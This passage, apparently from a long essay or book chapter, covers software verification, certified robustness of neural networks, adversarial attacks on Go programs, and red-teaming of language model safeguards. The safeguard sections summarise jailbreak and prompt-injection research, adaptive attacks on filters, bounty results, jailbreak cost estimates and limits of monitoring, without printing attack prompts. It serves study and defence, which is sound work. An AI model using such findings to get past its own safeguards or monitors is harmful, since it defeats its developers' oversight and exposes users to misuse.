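### Does this make later discovery inevitable again?

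These objections, like Böhme's reasons for distrusting guarantees, don't show that any particular verified system has a flaw. A proof also greatly reduces the places where a flaw could be. seL4's developers list about 1,200 lines of start-up code and 340 lines of Arm assembly code outside the main proof. At Heiser's rate for ordinary software, this code would contain about two to five bugs, compared with 10 to 30 in a whole kernel without a proof. Some would also be hard to exploit, because the start-up code finishes before any other program runs.

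Developers can often verify later what a proof leaves out. WPA2 now has a proof that covers key reinstallation, and seL4's developers have verified the compiler's output. They believe they could in theory eliminate each of their specific assumptions about software and hardware management, but they accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain.

This reply works best for documented gaps. Timing leaks were on seL4's list of exclusions, so a careful buyer could have known about them and kept secrets on a separate machine. Nobody had listed key reinstallation. No line of a specification shows that a requirement is missing, and a small specification can omit one as easily as a large program can contain a bug.

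Proof therefore narrows the claim that attackers will always find something, but how much depends on the system. If a component has a simple purpose that rarely changes, such as a kernel that has to keep programs' memory apart, and its owner respects the proof's assumptions, attackers may have no way to violate the proved property. In a hospital's records system, where the rules change and some are unwritten, people will very likely find flaws after release even if every line of code matches its specification. Flaws are even harder to rule out in a language model, which has no complete specification.

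## Try to prove properties of a trained neural network

The programmer of read_name could explain why each line was there, and the proof of the corrected function uses the same reasons. A trained neural network's code is a short program that multiplies and adds. Almost everything the network does depends on its weights, the numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. Nobody chooses an individual weight or knows what it is for, so a proof has to start from the numbers alone.

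Usually there is no specification either. Nobody can define in terms of pixels which pictures show a cat, which is why people train networks for the task. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties that they can state exactly, most often that small changes to a particular input don't change the network's answer. Whether such a property holds is decidable, but there are far too many inputs to try them all.

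### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Other networks often misclassified the same pictures, even when they had a different number of layers or were trained on different images. An attacker could therefore prepare an attack on their own network and use it against someone else's.

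*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that classifiers that just add up weighted inputs have the same weakness. To see how it can arise, suppose a classifier adds up the 3,072 colour values of a small picture, each between 0 and 1, with a weight of either +1 or −1. An attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by 2/255 and lowers the others by the same amount. No value changes by even 1% of its range, but the total rises by about 24. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.4. A tester who adds random noise to pictures could therefore easily miss a weakness that an attacker can exploit immediately.

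### Exact verification

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it isn't. Here is a network with two of them:

```
a = ReLU(x)
b = ReLU(−x)
y = a + b
```

Suppose x is between −1 and 1 and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. If x is positive, a equals x and b is zero, so y = x. If x is negative, a is zero and b equals −x, so y = −x. In both cases, y is linear in x and is at most 1. Any ReLU network breaks up into linear pieces like this, but one with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive units.

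*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method can always find one, or rule one out, in a reasonable time. Verification is hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

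Many practical cases are much easier than the worst one. Katz and colleagues' Reluplex method treats the network as a set of linear equations and at first lets some ReLUs have impossible values. It repairs these one at a time and splits a ReLU into two cases only when repairs aren't enough.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, each of which can be on or off, so there are up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Earlier tools had handled only 10 to 20 units in a single layer. Reluplex proved, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course.

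These proofs cover every input in the stated range, including any that an attacker might choose. They were possible partly because the networks take only five numbers as input, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so a person can write down what the advice should be. That is harder to do for an image, which consists of thousands of numbers that mean nothing individually.

### Bound propagation

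A faster method calculates a range for each unit and passes the ranges from layer to layer. In the small network, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5. The method doesn't track the fact that a and b can't both be large, just as the range analyser for read_name didn't track the connection between k and 1 − k.

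There are two ways to tighten the result. One is to split the input range at zero and calculate each half separately, which gives a maximum of 1 in both halves. The other is to replace the fixed limits with straight lines that depend on x:

```
a ≤ (1 + x)/2
b ≤ (1 − x)/2
y = a + b ≤ 1
```

The x cancels out, which proves the property without a split. The best current verifiers use lines first and split when the lines are too loose.

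Larger networks accumulate more of this looseness. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, says such methods can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice. They work less well on transformers, the networks behind language models, because transformers multiply computed values by each other, and these products are harder to bound with straight lines. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reports that fast methods for transformers often raise false alarms, and proposes tighter bounds for these multiplications.

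### The 2026 verification competition

Each year, teams run their verifiers on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest contest, held in July. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The problems included checks on the aircraft networks, with a limit of about two minutes each. Some of those checks had originally taken days or never finished.

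The success rate is high partly because the organisers choose problems small enough to attempt within their time limits. The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers set by training). The two image transformers in one set of problems had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their designers had reduced the number of layers to make them easier to verify. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the contest.

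Verifiers are ordinary software and belong to the trusted computing base. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the verifier in fourth place and one from the winner. To catch such errors, they include some networks with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds numbers, so an input very close to the limit can break the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, like those seL4's developers produce.

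AI has also made verifiers easier to build. Two people at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to write one called Vibecheck in two months. It came second, solving 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. But most of the difficulty comes from the networks themselves, and verifying them is still an NP-complete problem.

### Randomised smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random noise to many copies of an input, classify each copy and return the most common answer. If nearly all the noisy copies get the same answer, a small change to the original input can't alter the majority. This holds for any kind of network, so the method doesn't require analysing the weights.

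The size of the permitted change follows from the shape of the noise, a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the chance that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, A, and let p_B be the chance of the runner-up, B. The function Φ(z) gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If an attacker moves the input a distance d, the whole bell curve moves by d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, all the inputs classified as A lie on the side that the curve is moving away from:

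```
new chance of A ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)
new chance of B ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ)
```

A must still win as long as the first limit is higher than the second. They meet at the distance R, which is called the certified radius:

```
R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))
```

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this gives a distance of 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a picture with 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, an attacker could change any one value completely, or change every value by about 5/255, without altering the answer.

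p_A isn't known exactly, so it has to be estimated from samples. In a typical setup, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies to select the likely answer and another 10,000 to estimate its probability, with a 0.1% risk that the estimate is too high. If all 10,000 agree, the lower limit on p_A is about 99.93%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. With σ = 0.25, the radius then can't exceed 0.80, and a million samples would raise that limit only to about 1.09. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the picture harder to classify.

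### Certified accuracy in 2026

Certified robustness is a proof that a network's output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have such a proof.

Besides bound propagation and smoothing, researchers can design a network so that its output can't change quickly. If a score changes by at most K for each unit the input moves, and the winning class is ahead by m, the answer can't change until the input has moved at least m/K. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a value for K, but usually a very large one. For example, ten layers that can each double a change give K = 1,024. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds layers mainly from operations such as rotations, which don't stretch distances, so K stays at 1.

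Their largest network has two billion parameters, so a network no longer has to be small to be certified if its designers plan for certification from the start. The table compares recent results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes.

| Result | Pictures | Change covered | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
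| Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Every value by up to 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Every value by up to 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Distance 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Distance 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | Distance 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | Distance 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

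In the first row, the network gets about 16 of every 100 pictures wrong without any attack. The verifier proves that 66 of the others are safe and times out on about seven after 1,000 seconds each. The network also gets the remaining 11 or so right, but the verifier found a small change to each that fools it. An attacker who can choose which picture to alter would start with those.

On large pictures, distances are also smaller than they sound. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker spreads a distance of 1 evenly over them, each value changes by less than 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

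Smoothing does better on ImageNet at larger distances. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.7% at a distance of 1.5. It also reports some certificates at a distance of 2 with σ = 0.25. Justifying those with the standard smoothing formula would take more than ten million billion samples, so they must rely on some other argument as well.

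Progress has been uneven. Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at distance 1 by eight percentage points over earlier networks of the same kind. For ordinary ReLU networks, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) improved the best results on CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet by an average of 0.37 points.

### What a certificate leaves to the attacker

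A certificate for a picture covers only small changes to that picture. It doesn't cover a rotated copy or a sticker on the object, and each new picture needs its own certificate. A certificate is enough if the attacker can make only small changes, perhaps because a person will also look at the picture. An attacker who can submit anything has no reason to stay near a certified input.

Researchers have proved properties over all permitted inputs when each input consists of only a few numbers. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, networks classify a controlled machine's state as safe or unsafe. The verifier has to cover the machine's whole range of states, but each state is only two to six numbers, and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

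Text is much harder to verify, because a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10^47 different ten-token messages. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers may have to try every message. It recommends describing the permitted inputs with formal rules, so that a verifier can treat many messages as one case. It also argues against LipNeXt's approach of limiting how fast the output can change, because a language model sometimes has to react sharply to a single word, such as a "not" added to an instruction.

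One set of competition problems does involve language. A program first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies the sentence, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. To build a test, researchers reword a sentence in many ways and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The verifier then checks whether the network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The check covers more than the rewordings the researchers tried, but another rewording could fall outside the box. Nobody has verified the program that turns sentences into numbers, either. The network's designers suggest using such networks as filters in front of larger systems, which is more realistic than verifying the larger systems.

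### Proofs from understanding a network

Knowing how a network works could make a proof about it much shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, what procedure it follows. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) to prove how accurately some very small transformers return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63.

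From its dimensions, such a network has 8,320 parameters. Gross and colleagues found that it gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copies whatever gets the most attention. They wrote 102 kinds of proof that use this explanation to different degrees, and tried them on 151 trained networks. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Method | Calculations | Average accuracy proved |
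|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's parts separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second method needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first and still proves most of the true accuracy. The third proves much less of it because the explanation is incomplete. The network's weights also contain small irregularities that nobody can explain, and a proof must hold even if they combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting errors can grow quickly from one part of the network to the next until the proof guarantees almost nothing. A large language model has far more parts through which these errors could grow.

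Even a good bound of this kind gives limited protection against an attacker, because it concerns accuracy on random inputs. An accuracy of at least 95.3% still allows wrong answers on up to about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the proof doesn't identify which ones. On average, the networks actually fail on about 13,000 inputs.

Later researchers have extended the method to slightly harder tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as rearrangements of five objects. It also uses the proofs to test explanations of these networks, since an explanation that omits something important gives a weaker bound, and it found earlier explanations incomplete. People still had to write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the main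 obstacle to using the method on larger models. That paper tries to build the proof from a second network, trained to break the first network's internal activity into simpler parts.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American research group, has tried to understand small neural networks completely. Its *AlgZoo* collection contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They use a stricter standard than Gross and colleagues, who could leave parts of a network unexplained and accept a weaker bound.

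ARC's Jacob Hilton has since proposed a more modest goal in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August 2026 talk. The goal is to calculate a network's average error from its weights, at least as accurately as one could estimate it by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. This can be surprisingly difficult even for networks with only a few hundred parameters.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

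The board game Go shows what can happen when people have a clear goal but no proof. Its rules define exactly who wins, and the best programs play far better than any human. These programs also face an opponent in every game they train on, so they might seem unusually well prepared for attacks.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary used less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo and won more than 97% of games, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play above human level. Yet it loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, and KataGo doesn't recognise the danger until too late. Human experts learned to use this "cyclic attack", which also worked against several other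 programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the cyclic attack to its training. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. Finally, they trained a new program based on a transformer, in case the fault lay in KataGo's type of network. They then trained new adversaries against each repaired program:

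| Repair | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo needs only about 64 search steps to play above human level, so these programs were strong. The 91% result came from a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The other results came from variations on the ring. People could hardly tell some of these variations apart, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against another.

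The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo won most of its games against every earlier adversary. A separately trained adversary won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, but only 4% when KataGo used 4,096. During the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if researchers can find those attacks with less computing.

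A fix to KataGo is harder to verify than a fix to curl. When curl's maintainers fix a missing length check, they can read the new line and see that it covers every length. After retraining KataGo, its developers can see only that it now wins the games it has played. An amateur can learn from a short explanation to watch for surrounded rings of any shape, but nobody knows how to add that rule to the program's weights and confirm that it always applies.

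## Judge a language model's safeguards by attacking them

Like KataGo's developers, a language model's developers can't tell from its weights which attacks still work, and certified robustness would cover only small changes to known requests. Most of the evidence about safeguards therefore comes from people who try to beat them.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get help that the maker has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads, to make it act against the user. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests of a given kind, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new one for each question.

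### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Developers often test a defence on a published list of old attacks. If it blocks all 500 attacks on a list, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.6%, but only for attacks from the same source. Someone who knows how the defence works will write new attacks designed to beat it, which are called adaptive attacks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Most had let almost no attacks through in their developers' own tests.

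| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks that attackers supposedly don't know about | 2 | 95% for one, every case for the other |

One of the trained models let through 2% of the attacks on a fixed test but 96% of the adaptive ones. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either.

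Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario. On a smaller set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants succeeded 100% of the time. That comparison favours the humans because it combines the efforts of hundreds of people. Any human advantage may since have disappeared. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that by October 2026 an automated system at Anthropic had done better than human participants in 23 of 24 tests, and had found weaknesses in safety classifiers within 48 hours.

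The 2025 results don't show how much computing an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on it because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence at all. They accept that filters are still useful against casual attackers.

### How long experts need

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they had attacked. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But jailbreaking had become much harder. For one system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for questions about biological weapons. For another, released six months later, experts had to invent a new one and spent more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort.

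Companies' safeguards are strongest against biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, puts the time needed to break a model's safeguards at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Models with open weights, which anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard science test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its safeguards.

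Testers kept getting past safeguards in 2026. In February, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team had taken about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The earlier test, on biology, took seven hours, but hacking and biology have different safeguards, so the two times don't show whether protection has improved. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test.

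An ordinary attacker would probably need longer than the institute's experts. In an earlier round of testing, OpenAI gave the experts unreleased prototypes, let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off some protections so that they could examine others separately. The institute's record also has a recent gap, because Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

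### Bounties for breaking Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has paid the public to attack its constitutional classifiers, filters that check both what users ask and what the model answers. A language model writes the filters' training examples from a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe a first bounty of up to $15,000, for which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours. To win, they had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, and nobody did. But the prototype they attacked refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

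Anthropic opened a more usable version to everyone for a week in February 2025. 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight forbidden questions. Four participants got past the safeguards on all eight, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. That is about one complete success per 900 hours, compared with none in the 3,000 hours of the earlier test.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then tested a stronger version that uses less compute (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). In 1,700 hours of testing, no attack produced answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. Weeks later, the institute got past Anthropic's classifiers with an automated method that didn't need a person to write the jailbreak. Anthropic says in its documentation for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

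A bounty can show that a safeguard is weak, but if nobody claims it, that is only limited evidence that the safeguard works. Someone with a jailbreak worth more than the reward has a reason to keep it secret, as the holders of zero-days in the RAND study did.

### What a jailbreak costs

Putting a price on breaking safeguards makes them easier to compare. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. FAR.AI, an American research group, built a toolkit from known techniques, sent several hundred thousand prompts, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

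| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every field tested, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably above $14,000 |

FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against. The weaker results therefore reflect defences that some companies had not yet adopted, much as the software maker stopped searching after 28 flaws. The $14,000 figure is less informative because it applies to an attacker who uses this toolkit with little expertise, and a new kind of attack could cost much less.

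### From a test set to a million uses

Companies also need to know how often safeguards will fail in ordinary use. A language model chooses each token at random according to probabilities it calculates, so the same request may get a refusal thousands of times and a harmful answer once. Testers can often calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

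In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues found a pattern in these chances. If the worst request in a sample has a chance of 10^−L of producing the harmful answer, L shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the sample becomes ten times larger. Suppose testers try 1,000 requests and find that L halves at each step. They can then continue the series:

```
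worst of        10 requests:  10^−16    (measured)
worst of       100 requests:  10^−8     (measured)
worst of     1,000 requests:  10^−4     (measured)
worst of    10,000 requests:  10^−2   = 1%
worst of   100,000 requests:  10^−1   = 10%
worst of 1,000,000 requests:  10^−0.5 ≈ 32%
```

If the testers ran each of the 1,000 requests once, they would have only about a 0.6% chance of seeing any harmful answer. The forecast chances for a million requests add up to about six harmful answers. If the testers saw no harmful answers and had only that result to go on, they could use the rule of three to conclude only that a million requests would produce fewer than about 3,000.

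The forecast is sensitive to the factor. If L shrank by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2 after the first 1,000 requests, the worst request in a million would have a chance of 11% instead of 32%. Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on samples up to a thousand times larger than the original samples, and most were reasonably close. The method also depends on future requests resembling the test requests. Ordinary users' requests may, but an attacker searches for the requests at the bottom of the list.

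### Two theorems about what safeguards can't do

Wolf, Wies and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect such attacks in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They proved that if a model has any chance above zero of behaving in a certain way, some prompt makes that behaviour likely. Their proof treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, which has a tiny weight, α. As the model reads a prompt, its predictions shift towards whichever part would have been more likely to write that text. If every sentence of the prompt is twice as likely to come from the bad part, n sentences change the odds as follows:

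```
odds of the bad part ≈ α × 2^n

α = one in a billion:
    n = 10  gives about one in a million
    n = 30  gives about even odds
    n = 40  gives about 1,100 to 1
```

Reducing α a thousandfold through more training would therefore lengthen the necessary prompt by only about ten sentences.

The theorem assumes that a model behaves like such a mixture, that sentences can keep favouring the bad part, and that this part stays bad whatever the prompt contains. It would not apply to a model that had lost the behaviour completely, but ordinary language models give every possible token at least a tiny probability. A strict limit on the length of prompts would also help, as the line for ten sentences shows. The theorem covers only the model, so a filter could still stop the prompt or the answer. Wolf and colleagues proved that a suitable prompt exists, but not that an attacker could find it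 with a realistic amount of effort.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a certain amount of computing. A powerful model can do enough computing to solve such a puzzle, but a filter can't, because it has to run quickly and with little computing. The paper proves a similar limit for filters that check the model's answers.

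This result depends on the standard cryptographic assumption that nobody can solve these puzzles quickly. It also requires a filter with less computing power than the model, and a model that will solve the puzzle and act on what it finds. The result doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, although such a filter would be expensive to run. It also doesn't apply to safeguards that use the model's internal activity, such as the classifiers OpenAI added to GPT-5.6 to detect hacking requests, but that doesn't guarantee they work.

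### How much a defender has to invest

Both theorems concern a fixed model or filter, but companies keep repairing theirs. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) ask when repeated testing and repair are enough. Suppose there are N possible attacks, and each round of testing has at least a chance ε of finding any given attack that still works. If every repair succeeds and no later update undoes it, the chance that any attack still works after t rounds is at most N × (1 − ε)^t. With a million attacks and ε = 1%, about 1,700 rounds bring this bound below 5%.

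Keeping ε at 1% is difficult because even a billion tests per round would have a negligible chance of including any particular ten-token message. Repairs therefore have to cover whole families of attacks. Majumdar and Chavan use a formula for random testing to compare repairing attacks singly with repairing them by family. If 10,000 attacks fall into 100 equal families, a tester needs about 98,000 tests on average to stop them all when each repair stops one attack, but only about 520 when each repair stops a family. They also note that new features, such as longer conversations, add new attacks. A defender could then eventually stop every particular attack and still always have others left to repair.

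The second half of the paper is about money. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before responding. Here the defender chooses how quickly to find weaknesses, m, and how quickly to end a successful attack, μ. The attacker then decides how much effort to put into searching:

```
the attacker gives up if   m × μ ≥ θ,   where θ = v × r / c
otherwise                  chance of a successful attack = 1 − √(m × μ / θ)

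v = attacker's gain per unit of time that the attack keeps working
r = how quickly the attacker's effort finds a weakness
c = cost of a unit of the attacker's effort
```

In the paper's standard example, m and μ start at 1 and θ is 4, so an attack succeeds half the time. The defender can deter the attacker by doubling both speeds or quadrupling one. If each unit of time under attack costs the defender 8, doing nothing costs 4 on average. If an extra unit of m costs 0.6 and an extra unit of μ costs 1.2, the cheapest deterrent raises m to about 2.8 and μ to about 1.4. It costs 1.6, which is less than the cost of doing nothing.

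If the attacker's costs fall to an eighth of what they were, perhaps because AI does the searching, θ rises to 32 and deterrence costs the defender 7.8. Majumdar and Chavan calculate that the defender then does best to invest only in faster repair and accept an average total cost of 4.1. Attacks succeed about 73% of the time, but faster repair ends them sooner. Like the software maker, this defender could prevent the attacks but chooses not to, because prevention would cost more.

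The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured these speeds and costs for a real system. The model assumes that the attacker stops benefiting once the defender repairs the weakness. This is reasonable for someone misusing an AI agent to break into computers, but not for someone who wanted a recipe for a weapon and has already copied it.

### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

Software flaws are mostly separate, so people can count them. When two people report a missing check in the same line of curl, its maintainers know they have one flaw. Jailbreaks are harder to tell apart. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models by combining known techniques, and these could exploit hundreds of flaws or a few flaws through many wordings. The only way to tell is to see whether one repair stops them all. Until someone has made that repair, capture-recapture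 can't give a meaningful estimate of how many jailbreaks remain.

A repair to curl also lasts until someone edits the code again. But training a model to refuse one kind of request changes weights that it uses for everything else, and later training can undo the repair. Majumdar and Chavan assume that later training doesn't undo repairs, though they cite research in which it weakened a model's safety behaviour. To guard against this, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. This check covers only the stored jailbreaks, so a new wording of an old one might still work.

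Companies that run a model on their own servers have one advantage over Mozilla, which is that a repair reaches every user at once, with no patch gap. With open weights, the gap never closes, because people can keep the old version and remove its safeguards.

The third difference is that nobody can say exactly what counts as a flaw. Shortly after Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. There is no specification to settle such a dispute, and testers use different criteria. FAR.AI measures the share of requests that a jailbreak works on, while the institute compares the answers with those of an unprotected model. Curl's maintainers also have to use judgement about what counts as a flaw, but anyone can check whether a program writes outside its buffer.

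Some rules for AI systems are equally precise. A designer can enforce "Never send this file to a stranger", for example, with ordinary software that limits what the model can do. But Mozilla's argument that defects are finite helps little with harmful advice, because it depends on flaws that people can recognise and remove for good.

### Could imperfect safeguards be enough?

A company doesn't have to stop every jailbreak if attackers give up or get caught first. Gaynor makes this argument about ordinary software, and the rise from ten minutes to seven hours supports it. OpenAI combines the model's refusals with filters and a later search for signs of abuse, and it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. In OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

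A refusal rate of 91.5% would be weak protection by itself. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 59% chance of at least one success in ten tries. Account bans can change this. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of getting the account banned. The attacker's chance of succeeding before a ban is then:

```
0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 9%
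```

The attacker would need about 11 accounts on average. That is a serious obstacle if each account requires proof of identity, but a minor one if it requires only an email address. If the monitor caught only 1% of failures, the chance would rise to 50%.

Bans should work particularly well against automated attacks that send huge numbers of requests. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that their own automated method set off many alarms while searching, and they recommended monitoring requests in batches as well as one at a time. But a case study the institute published in November 2026 shows how one part of an evaluation can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

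The stronger objection is that attackers can choose which model to attack. Someone who can't break Claude Fable 5 for $14,000 could try Grok 4.5 for $58, and someone running an open model at home needs no account and can't be banned. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. It therefore describes strong safeguards as an "adaptation buffer" that gives defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. A few months could be enough to repair many of the software flaws that a new model can find, but preparing for a new biological weapon would probably take much longer.

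## Put verified software around an unverified model

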